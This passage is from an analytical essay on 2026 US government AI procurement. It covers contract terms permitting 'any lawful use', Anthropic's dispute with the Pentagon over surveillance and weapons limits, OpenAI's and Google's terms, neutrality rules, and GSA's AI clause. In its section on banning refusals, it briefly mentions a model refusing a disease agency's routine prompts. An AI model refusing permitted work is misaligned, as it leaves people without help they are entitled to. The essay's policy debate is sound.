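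OpenAI's agreement is her main example. The company announced it hours after Hegseth said Anthropic would be designated a supply chain risk, a finding that excludes a supplier's products on security grounds. By 2 March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had posted on X amendments covering domestic surveillance, after employees of OpenAI and Google signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position and some users organised a boycott. The change came from public pressure rather than a formal legal review. Since a few days of bad publicity were enough to add terms to the agreement, the parties could presumably also remove terms by renegotiating in private.

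The example is good evidence that these terms are unstable, but "regulation by contract" describes only part of what happened. The "any lawful use" demand came from a memo covering the whole department, and the department and its suppliers bargained over each supplier's exceptions. The memo's rule received no more public deliberation than the contracts did. Replacing separate deals with a uniform rule would therefore not answer Tillipman's objection if an official could still issue the rule by memo.

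A restriction in a contract can also last longer than one in military policy. The department can rewrite Directive 3000.09 by itself, but it usually needs the supplier's consent to remove a restriction from a contract. This protection is limited because the government can end a contract for its own convenience and buy from a supplier that doesn't insist on the restriction. Tillipman also warns that the treatment of Anthropic gives other companies a reason to accept whatever terms the government demands.

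### Speed and the FAR overhaul

The White House's budget office, OMB (2026), argues that purchasing "should be judged by whether agencies can deliver capability faster". This argument has some merit for AI. The proposed rule on foreign ownership has a 2021 case number, so a rule on language models that took as long would have been started before ChatGPT existed. A contract can set a new test threshold in weeks, and a bad threshold affects one programme instead of the whole department.

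That is a good reason to keep the 95% figure out of the DFARS, but a much weaker reason to leave bulk surveillance of Americans to contracts. Whether the armed forces should be allowed to conduct such surveillance does not depend on which model they use, so Congress can decide the question without knowing any test scores.

General rules can take less than five years. GSA issued the first version of its civilian AI clause on 6 March 2026 and revised it in response to public comments. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that the revised clause took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA did this in about seven months by using a deviation ahead of formal rulemaking. The Pentagon could presumably do the same, and a standard clause would give both sides a starting point that did not depend on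 who was negotiating.

Flexible contracts also need capable negotiators. *Governance as a “Blocker”* describes an acquisition workforce shrinking through retirements, buyouts and job cuts while the January strategy calls for it to exercise more discretion. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive oversight steps such as testing. An understaffed office is more likely to accept a supplier's standard terms or forget to add terms that no rule requires.

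The current overhaul of the FAR increases reliance on individual deals. A 2025 executive order set a policy of keeping only the FAR provisions that are required by statute or essential to sound purchasing. The FAR Council, which consists of OMB's procurement policy office, the Defense Department, GSA and NASA, responded with model deviations. According to the National Law Review, it posted them on a government website without formally publishing them in the Federal Register, and agencies had 30 days to adopt them. Nearly all did, so the government was buying under rewritten rules before formal rulemaking began in June 2026.

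By 18 September the FAR Council had issued eight of the 12 proposed rules that will together rewrite the FAR, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). The September batch would reduce the requirements for commercial purchases. The public had 30 days to comment on it, and the council gave no date for final rules. An earlier proposal would add a process for regulations to expire, according to Hogan Lovells' *FAR Council releases multiple RFO proposed rules*. An AI clause added to the FAR might then need periodic renewal.

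The formal stage restores some of the deliberation that Tillipman wants. Pillsbury's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026) reports that the council is using this stage to materially revise some of the deviations' policies. But contractors have the most obvious reason to take part. Jackson Lewis' *DoD Seeks Contractors' Input on Major Defense FAR Supplement Overhaul* reports that the Pentagon asked them for recommendations in February, before its own formal rulemaking. People who might be wrongly targeted or watched are unlikely to comment on a procurement rule.

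A new DFARS clause on AI behaviour would probably have to start in Congress. The official interviewed by Defense Acquisition Magazine said the department was in "a deregulatory mode", and a clause required by statute would automatically pass the executive order's test. Congress already did this for AI security in section 1513. For AI behaviour, it would need to add a deadline and specify that the clause covers commercial models and the developers behind an integrator's product.

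## Writing the term on permitted uses

A contract can define a model's permitted uses in two main ways. An "any lawful use" (or "all lawful uses") term lets the government use the model for any purpose the law allows. A named prohibition forbids a specific use even if the law permits it. The choice between them matters for uses that are legal but that the supplier or the public would not accept. It makes no difference for most uses, because the law already forbids them or nobody objects to them.

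Suppose the security office at a naval base buys phone-location and web-browsing records on 200,000 people in the surrounding county, nearly all of them US citizens. It asks a model to combine the records into a profile of each person's home, workplace, daily routine and regular contacts. The US government can buy such records without a warrant, as Amodei pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). A lawful-use term might well allow the request, but a prohibition on mass surveillance probably would not. Several of the terms that the Pentagon and its suppliers discussed in 2026 fall between these two.

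### The January 2026 memo

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth chose lawful use as the rule for the whole department in his AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services. He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

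The instruction about models may go further than the contract language. Tillipman thinks it can reasonably be read to cover technical safeguards and refusals as well as contract terms. On that reading, the department does not want a model that refuses lawful military requests. The phrase "usage policy" also fits a narrower reading that does not cover trained refusals.

Both instructions appear in a passage that redefines "responsible AI", under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The passage leaves out the safeguards in the department's 2020 principles, such as traceability and the ability to switch a system off. It requires models with no usage-policy constraints and no ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. Hegseth did not repeal the 2020 principles, but told the department's chief digital and AI office to bring all existing AI guidance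 into line with the memo.

The memo's emphasis on speed helps explain the preference for one standard term. Hegseth wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An office that replaces its models that often will not want to renegotiate permitted uses with each supplier.

The standard wording does not appear to be public, even though the deadline has passed. The legal site LexBlog noted after the memo came out that the department had not yet released the wording. The phrase alone leaves open, among other things, whether "lawful" refers to the law at signing or at the time of use, and what happens if the supplier and the department disagree about the law. Civilian drafters left a similar gap. In the version of GSA's AI clause that the law firm Thompson Hine analysed,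 the contractor licenses its AI for "any lawful Government purpose", but the clause does not define the phrase.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

The department had asked Anthropic for a lawful-use term before the memo, in the autumn of 2025, when the two were discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company said in its complaint that the department had previously agreed to both. They were already in force when the department's counterintelligence agency granted Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

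Amodei and Under Secretary Emil Michael argued over the restrictions by email from December 2025. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the consequences of a mistake, but he did not oppose such weapons in principle. In his public statement of 26 February, he said that they "may prove critical for our national defense" and that the department had not accepted his offer of joint research to make the systems more reliable.

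Anthropic also had a technical worry about surveillance, that Claude could end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended", but its main argument was about the law. Agencies could already buy scattered records of a person's movements, browsing and associations, each fairly harmless alone. AI can automatically assemble these records into a picture of each person's life for a whole population, and Anthropic argued that legislators had not written existing law with that in mind.

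The case for the weapons restriction is that the model is not good enough, so the restriction should lapse once tests show otherwise. A drafter could tie it to a test, for example by lifting it when the model's error rate on realistic targets falls below an agreed figure. No test score would justify lifting the surveillance restriction, because the case for it is mostly that the model is very good, and that case gets stronger with each new version. Anthropic also had non-technical reasons. The California court quoted its position that giving up the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

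The Pentagon has said it has no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, but wants contracts to allow any lawful use, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon* (2026), which carries Reuters reporting. Amodei wrote that, to his knowledge, the two exceptions had not slowed the armed forces' adoption of Claude. These statements suggest that the two sides were arguing mainly about future cases and who would decide them.

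The emails became blunter. Michael called the guardrails "just not workable" and offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). Amodei objected that US law does permit domestic surveillance, and that the department's draft language seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and told Anthropic's representatives that their concerns were "understandable", but that the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The act gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Amodei refused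 on 26 February and offered to help the department move to another provider. Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation the next day.

### The disputed offer of real-time exceptions

Part of the dispute was about how a named prohibition would work in an emergency. In early December 2025, Michael asked Amodei whether Anthropic's rule on autonomous weapons would interfere if missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them.

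The two sides give conflicting accounts of Anthropic's answer. Michael told Pirate Wires that his scenario left 90 seconds to act, and that Anthropic replied, "just call me every time something happens and you need an exception". A defence official gave The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) a similar account involving an intercontinental ballistic missile. Albergotti reported in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (2026) that an Anthropic spokesman called the claim "patently false" and said every version of the company's proposed contract language would have allowed missile defence. Both sides could be partly right if someone made a careless remark in the meeting and the written drafts allowed more than the remark suggested.

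Michael later cited the December meeting as his basis for telling the department that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations. The California court found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had sought to restrict operational decisions beyond the usage policies. The scenario also overstates the practical stakes, because Anthropic cannot switch off a deployed model. A commander who skipped the call would have breached a contract but still had a working system.

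Whatever Amodei said, Michael had a good point about drafting. An exception that depends on a phone call is useless when there are 90 seconds to act. A written exception takes no time to use, and Directive 3000.09 contains one, which exempts certain human-supervised defences of bases and ships from senior review. But a written exception covers only what its drafters thought of, and Michael described trying to imagine every future wartime scenario that would need one. A Pentagon official summed up the complaint to Albergotti as "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." Michael also told Amodei that the department does not distinguish between defensive and offensive weapons, and a missile-defence exception depends on that distinction.

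A lawful-use term avoids this problem because it needs no list. But it also allows every lawful use that the drafters would have wanted to forbid if they had thought of it.

### OpenAI's terms and the March amendment

OpenAI accepted a term permitting lawful use and tried to build limits into it. It signed the contract on 27 February and published extracts the next day. The published contract language is weaker than the three "red lines" listed in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026): no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

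The contract lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. The department sets its own operational requirements, so they restrain it very little. The system may not direct autonomous weapons by itself where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of these requires human control, this limit does not apply. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is not obviously the same as human control, so a lawyer for the department could argue that the condition is seldom met. The limit on other high-stakes decisions likewise applies only where existing authorities require a human to approve the decision.

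On surveillance, the February text promised that the department would comply with the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches, and with several named laws and orders when handling private information for intelligence. It also ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. But almost any internal rule would make monitoring constrained, and records that anyone can buy may not count as private.

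After a public backlash, OpenAI and the department agreed on two further sentences, which OpenAI published on 2 March. Under the first, the department must not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. In the second, the department says it understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Neither side had formally signed the new language when Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) appeared a day later. OpenAI has since said that its signed agreement reflects its red lines.

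The most valuable part of the amendment is its mention of commercially acquired data, because current law is weakest there. But its first sentence opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which could either give the reason for a prohibition that stands by itself or limit the prohibition to surveillance that those laws already forbid. Tillipman favours something close to the second reading, because the agreement as a whole defines its limits by reference to laws and policies that the Pentagon interprets.

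The second sentence counts against her reading. If the law lets agencies buy the data, a ban that went no further than the law would leave the words about commercial data with little effect, and courts generally try to give every term of a contract some effect. The department could answer that the sentence begins "For the avoidance of doubt", a phrase lawyers use to clarify an obligation rather than enlarge it. OpenAI probably has the stronger argument, but a company that wanted a flat prohibition could have deleted that phrase.

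The word "intentionally" is a bigger problem. Tillipman points out that the parties could disagree about whether the term covers only use for the purpose of monitoring Americans, or also information about particular Americans that emerges from a broader task. For example, an analyst who asks a model to trace a foreign spy's contacts may get back the routines of several hundred citizens without having set out to watch them. Compliance then depends on how an official describes the task. Tillipman proposes defining surveillance to include foreseeable by-products, or requiring a set procedure whenever they appear.

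OpenAI also says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws and policies "as they exist today", so its systems must meet current standards even if the government later relaxes them. The published extracts offer little support for this. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) points to the phrase "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law", which has no date. Without one, "applicable law" would normally mean the law in force when the department uses the system.

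Drafters can tie a contract to one version of a rule by giving its date, which is why standard federal clauses carry the month and year of their text. OpenAI's extracts do this once, in the sentence about testing autonomous systems, which cites Directive 3000.09 as dated 25 January 2023. The sentence about human control refers only to "Department policy", which the department can rewrite, and the White House has already ordered an update of the directive. An unpublished provision may fix the versions of the other rules, but it would fix only the text of the law. Tillipman notes that the parties' agreement about what the law requires lasts only until the government changes its interpretation.

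OpenAI also announced that the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. This limit may be easier to check, because it is simpler to establish who is using a model than why. But the affirmation is not in the contract language OpenAI published. The armed services and regional commands also have their own intelligence staffs, which may or may not count as "agencies".

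The company puts more weight on its technical arrangements than on this wording. It runs the model in the cloud, keeps control of its safety filters and has security-cleared staff working with the department. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon, which the contract does not cover. That excludes a drone with ChatGPT on board, but it does not prevent a model on a server from choosing the targets for a strike that other systems carry out.

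Outsiders cannot settle these questions because they have only part of the contract. A Freedom of Information Act lawsuit produced more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, about the department's deals with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The pages indicate that OpenAI's February deal amended its prototype agreement of July 2025. The government blacked out all of the amended version's "System Oversight" section. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that another released document asked for models with "minimal refusal rates", but that OpenAI and the department say it was a draft and that the signed contract has no such term.

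### Google and the May 2026 agreements

Google reached its own agreement for classified work in late April. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that a source confirmed the agreement permits "all lawful use". Google also reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own.

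The Jerusalem Post published the reported wording, which Reuters could not verify. The parties agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons and target selection, "without appropriate human oversight and control". They also agree that Google gets no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Contract drafters normally use "shall not" for a duty, and "should not" reads more like advice. The human oversight condition makes sense for weapons, but it appears to cover surveillance too, so mass surveillance might be acceptable if an official supervised it. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly criticised the deal as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", which is roughly right if the reported text is accurate.

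The agreements for classified networks that the department announced on 1 May cover eight companies: SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* gives no contract terms beyond the phrase "lawful operational use". A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were already on contract and others were still settling the details (*Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). The eight companies may not all have accepted the same wording, particularly since some supply chips or hosting and others supply models.

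The agreements affect bargaining even without published terms. Michael said the department had learned that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". If a developer insists on a named prohibition, the department can now turn to other suppliers on the same networks.

### The naval base's request under each wording

The naval base's request shows how much the wording matters. The answers below are interpretations of the text, and no court has ruled on them.

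| Wording | May the office build the 200,000 profiles? | Who interprets the term first? | What remains unclear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" | Yes, if the department's lawyers find it lawful | The department | How privacy law applies to bought data that AI combines |
| Anthropic's prohibition on mass surveillance | Probably not | The department in practice, because Anthropic cannot see the use | How many people make surveillance "mass" |
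| OpenAI's February terms | Probably, with some internal limits | The department | Whether bought records are "private" and what "unconstrained" means |
| OpenAI's March amendment | Probably not | The department, though OpenAI may be able to detect some uses | The effect of "intentionally" and "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Google's reported terms | Perhaps, if officials supervise the work | The department | Whether "should not" creates a duty |

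"Lawful" is more complicated than it looks in the first row. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts federal records about how people exercise their First Amendment rights, so a list of residents who attend protests would be much harder to defend than a list of commuting routes. Intelligence units also work under different rules from base security. Whether a request is lawful may therefore depend on which office makes it and how that office describes the purpose. Usually, only the department's own lawyers will see the request.

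Anthropic's prohibition has the clearest aim, but "mass surveillance" has no settled boundary. It surely covers monitoring 200,000 people and not a single suspect, but it is hard to tell from the term whether it covers the 400 people who live beside the base's fence. The department could also argue that surveillance means collecting information, so a model that only sorts records the office already owns isn't doing surveillance. Michael's complaint that the restrictions were unworkable is more persuasive for cases like these than for missiles.

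A drafter could avoid most of the disputed words by describing what the model produces:

> The department shall not use the model to compile profiles of people in the United States from commercially acquired data for any purpose, even if the law permits it. This does not apply to people who have consented as part of a security clearance or who are named in a court order. If the model produces such a profile as a by-product of other work, the department shall delete it within five days and record the deletion.

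This clause does not depend on what counts as "mass", "surveillance" or "intentional", and the deletion rule deals with the by-products that worry Tillipman. But an analyst who found an American in contact with a foreign spy would have to go to a court before using the model to look further into bought records, and the department might reasonably want another exception. The clause also covers only one source of data, so camera footage or files from another agency would need separate terms.

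### Who should decide

The argument for the lawful-use term is about democratic control. The armed forces answer to an elected president and to laws that Congress passes, while a company answers to its owners. Michael argued that a firm cannot sell AI to the department and then refuse to "let it do Department of War things" (Fortune, 2026). A rule that let suppliers limit military operations would also apply to suppliers with very different views from Anthropic's, including one that refused to let its model help defend a particular ally. A headquarters that used three models could also have to follow three lists of forbidden uses during a war.

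This argument is strong against letting a company rule on individual operations, but weaker against a company that states its limits before the sale. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and that it could choose another contractor. Declining to sell something is not a veto if the buyer can get it elsewhere. In February the department largely could not, because Claude was one of very few models available for classified work, so Anthropic's refusal had unusual force. The May agreements have reduced that worry, although Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in October, in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. Hegseth also concluded more from the appeal to elected government than it supports. Congress did not vote for the January memo, and "any lawful use" gives the department every power that Congress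 has not yet considered.

Developers have a different kind of authority that comes from knowing the product. A helicopter's manufacturer, for example, can set a maximum load without being accused of taking over military policy. Amodei similarly described his proposals as arising from how the models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". Even rare failures can be serious at scale. If a model attached the wrong person's records to 1 profile in 1,000, a programme covering 260 million adults would produce 260,000 false profiles, far more than officials could check by hand.

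But this reasoning justifies a limit only while the fault lasts, and the department can run its own tests and reach a different conclusion. It does not really justify the ban on surveillance, which Anthropic would presumably want to keep even if Claude never made a mistake. The company has to justify that ban by a seller's freedom to decide what it sells. That is a good reason for Anthropic to decline, but it does not stop a less scrupulous competitor from permitting surveillance.

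Tillipman would leave these questions to Congress and the courts. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, is a critic of military AI, but she too told The Intercept that it was worrying for private companies to make decisions in warfare "that are ultimately state obligations". The point is especially strong for domestic surveillance, because the people in the profiles have no say in the contract's terms. Two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT, filed a brief in Anthropic's appeals court case about how much data the department and other agencies already collect and the dangers of applying AI to it (ACLU and CDT 2026). Legislators are the obvious people to weigh those dangers against the needs of a base commander.

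In April, Axios found Congress far from passing limits on military AI, although advocacy groups had proposals ready, including a "five-second rule" meant to give a human operator time to think before an AI weapon fires. Until Congress acts, the department still has to sign contracts, and no wording is neutral. A term that permits any lawful use allows whatever Congress hasn't prohibited, while a term that names prohibited uses bans them even though Congress hasn't.

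The better default depends on which mistake is easier to undo. If a ban on profiling turns out to be too strict, the department loses some intelligence until someone changes the contract. If permission turns out to be too broad, the profiles already exist and may have spread to other offices. That favours a ban on profiling that expires when Congress legislates on the subject. The choice is closer for weapons, because a ban could lead to deaths in a war against an enemy that has no such ban, so a limit tied to test results makes more sense. The department could itself offer the profiling term to every supplier without conceding that any of them had a right to demand it. By its own account, it doesn't want to do anything the term would forbid.

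## Writing a rule about content: truthfulness, neutrality and refusals

A content rule applies to a model's answers, whereas a ban on profiling limits only what the naval base may do with the model. The fullest attempt to write a content rule into government purchasing is a set of US rules that began with an order against "woke AI" and now includes contract templates for the Pentagon.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It allows agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires it to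 be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), as quoted by Harper. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

A tester could in theory judge whether an answer is truthful without knowing anything about the company behind the model. Neutrality depends largely on the developer's intent, so a model that leans one way only because its training text did may not break the rule against built-in judgments. That rule is also partly a disclosure rule, because it exempts judgments the user can readily see. A developer that published its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question, could arguably keep opinionated instructions in it. DEI was a poor choice as the only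 example in a rule about neutrality, because it points suppliers to one side of politics.

### What M-26-04 requires

On 11 December 2025, the director of the White House's budget office, OMB, issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo usually called M-26-04. It required agencies to include contract terms on both principles in every new solicitation or order for a language model, and restated the principles without the reference to DEI. Agencies should also amend existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before they use an option to extend one. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies and give staff a way to report outputs that break the principles. The memo expires after two years unless OMB decides otherwise.

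An agency must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, user guides, a channel for complaints about outputs (a general inbox will do), and a model, system or data card that summarises the training, known risks and test scores. Large developers publish most of this anyway, so complying takes them little effort. An officer who has collected all of it may still have little evidence about whether the model is neutral.

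An agency can ask for more if its planned use warrants it. The longer list covers training steps that affect factual accuracy, the system prompt's guidance on contested questions, the kinds of output that filters block, and the vendor's own tests for bias and accuracy. It also covers training outside the United States, changes made to comply with another government's regulations, and anything a reseller or integrator has added on top of the model. Agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as the weights. Vought expected agencies to fit their questions to the planned use. His example was a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, where truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality.

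The contract terms mostly enforce these documentation requirements. Agencies should make the relevant disclosure requirements material to eligibility and payment, which supports ending the contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The clearest breach is therefore withholding a document or refusing to fix a problem, and a single slanted answer from the model would make a much weaker case.

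### Which defence purchases the rules cover

M-26-04 applies to the military departments but exempts national security systems, although Vought encouraged agencies to apply it to those systems where practicable. The legal definition of these systems covers those used for intelligence, command and weapons, and those that always operate under the procedures for classified information. It also covers systems critical to a military mission, except those used for routine administration such as payroll, logistics and personnel management.

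The Pentagon issued its own guidance on 20 October 2026, more than seven months after OMB's deadline. John Tenaglia, who heads its contracting policy office, sent the guidance to acquisition leaders in the Army, Navy and Air Force, the defence agencies, and the commands for special operations, cyber operations and transport. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) had set mandatory procedures in May for that department, including its nuclear weapons agency.

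Its three templates follow the stages of a purchase. The first is for choosing disclosures, the second is for the solicitation, and the third is for the statement of work, whose wording binds the winning bidder.

Compliance is mandatory, but OMB's directive exempts national security systems, so the guidance presumably does not require anyone to use the templates for those systems. If so, defence purchases divide roughly as follows.

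| Purchase | Does M-26-04 require the terms? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Office assistants on GenAI.mil | Probably | Routine administration on an unclassified network |
| The same assistants for planning an operation | Unclear | The work may be critical to a mission, but the exemption depends on the system |
| A language model in Maven | No | Intelligence and command of forces |
| Any model on a classified network | No | Permanent protection as classified information |
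| A free, open-source model | No | Agencies should still check it before use |
| A contractor's own use of AI for paperwork | No | Incidental to the contract |

M-26-04 does not mention other transaction agreements, which are not procurement contracts in the usual legal sense. This could be a large gap, because the Pentagon used them for at least some of its July 2025 deals with model developers.

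Neutrality is still the policy on classified networks, because NSPM-11 forbids ideological bias in national security AI and Hegseth objects to ideological "tuning" in his January memo. For exempt systems, Vought referred agencies to Directive 3000.09 and the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy, neither of which deals with political slant. M-26-04 does not require a supplier to Maven to provide even the four basic documents.

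### The civilian clause, from February to October

GSA turned the principles into standard contract terms in its civilian AI clause, and rewrote the terms twice before the clause took effect in October. The February draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), combined the principles with a broad licence and a ban on some refusals. GSA published a much-revised draft in June.

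| Subject | February draft | June draft | Text effective 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted purposes | "Any lawful Government purpose" | The work described in the contract or order | No sign that the broad licence returned |
| Refusals based on supplier policy | Forbidden | Ban removed | No sign that the ban returned |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow both principles | A duty to "ensure" that the model follows them | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
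| Government testing | At any time, with secret benchmarks | The same, but GSA must disclose them if it acts on a finding of bias | For bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content" |
| After a failure | Suspension until the supplier fixes it; supplier may owe removal costs | Written notice first; contracting officer caps the costs | Suspension at any time; costs capped at 25% of the order |

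The February draft let an agency and a supplier revise the lawful-use terms (the licence and the ban on refusals) for a single order, but not the neutrality terms. The June draft dropped the licence and the ban, and limited the government to the commercial features it needed for the contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

The October text gives a supplier's usage policy only limited protection. The clause takes precedence over any conflicting policies or terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. If the order plainly describes a use that the developer forbids, the supplier would be unwise to rely on the developer's policy.

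GSA tightened the neutrality terms in June and loosened them in October. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) identifies them as the only part of the June draft that became stricter. That draft no longer named DEI, but it listed ways ideology might enter a model, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning, system prompts and the reference documents a model retrieves. In October GSA removed the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. It also dropped the requirement that a model be "truthful" from the main sentence on factual answers, which Will quotes. It asked suppliers for reasonable efforts instead of a result, so a company can sign without promising something it doesn't know how to deliver.

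Some of the old rule survives. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that suppliers must still provide, on request, documents and testing methods tied to "unbiased AI principles", although the clause no longer lists them. The executive order also remains in force, so agencies must still buy models that follow the principles.

Defence buyers can get this clause through GSA's contracts, but there appears to be no public example of one doing so. The February draft defined "Government" as anyone entitled to buy through GSA, which includes the Pentagon. The law firm Alston & Bird says the clause is intended for GSA's government-wide contracts, and GSA planned to add it to its schedule on 6 November. A defence office that orders a model from the schedule should then receive the clause with it. The clause is not automatically included in contracts the Pentagon writes itself, or in its other transaction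 agreements.

### Why a ban on refusals is hard to write

The February draft prohibited an AI system from refusing work "based on the Contractor’s or Service Provider’s discretionary policies", but specified that this did not require retraining the model or altering its weights. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) points out that the ban would have affected filters and other guardrails that operate when the model produces an answer.

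The ban would apparently still have allowed refusals that come from training. This makes it hard to apply, because a user sees much the same message whether a filter blocked the request or the model learned to decline it. A supplier that wanted to keep a restriction could also have moved it from a filter into the next version's training. The ban might not have helped the disease agency whose prompts Claude refused.

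The draft also required suppliers to report, within seven days, any change that materially weakened a model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints in ways that affected lawful use. GSA evidently wanted models to have guardrails, but it also wanted to know about them and to stop suppliers from using them to enforce their own policies, which is a reasonable aim but hard to express in one sentence.

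A better clause would test the model on the agency's own work. The agency could collect 500 routine prompts from its staff and require the model to answer at least 99% of them usefully. A refusal would count as a failure whatever its cause. The supplier could keep any safeguards that don't interfere with the work. This requirement would also be more precise than the request for "minimal refusal rates" in the Pentagon's unsigned draft with OpenAI.

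### The administration's case and its critics

The administration has good reason to care about slant, because an official who asks a model for facts usually cannot see how the developer has shaped the answer. A buyer is also entitled to specify what it wants. Vought's stated aim was reliable output free from "harmful ideological biases or social agendas". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the civil liberties group Electronic Frontier Foundation, agrees that the government should test models for bias.

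She objects to testing them for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that people will understand differently. She told Will that it could become code for refusing to work with a supplier if officials have decided its content is ideological. In August her organisation had joined three others in asking GSA to remove the "ill-defined" principles, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that also signed. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another signatory, thinks the October wording still leaves an official some room to pressure a vendor, but less than the drafts did. That seems right, because "objectivity" is open to interpretation, but a supplier that only has to make reasonable efforts can defend itself by showing what it did.

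Tillipman, who greeted the October text with "Hallelujah", called the original requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually". Contractors made the contractual point at length. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes a contractors' coalition as saying its members "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule and called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of another company's model. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to vouch for a model it gets through a click-through agreement it cannot negotiate.

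These objections are stronger against a guarantee than against a duty of care. Palantir cannot retrain another company's model, but it chooses which model to build into its product and can test it first. GSA moved towards this position in October, when it asked prime contractors for "best efforts" in vetting their AI subcontractors and limited flow-down to subcontractors that handle government data. A government office may also get slanted answers from a good model by writing a one-sided system prompt, which supports the Business Software Alliance's request that GSA recognise the shared responsibilities of developers and government customers.

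The argument over secret benchmarks is more evenly balanced. ACT (2026), a trade group, asked GSA to disclose the benchmarks when it signs a contract, since a supplier can hardly meet a standard it has never seen. But a supplier that knows the questions can train a model to pass the test. GSA could publish its marking rules and a few sample questions and keep the rest of the test secret.

### One disputed question

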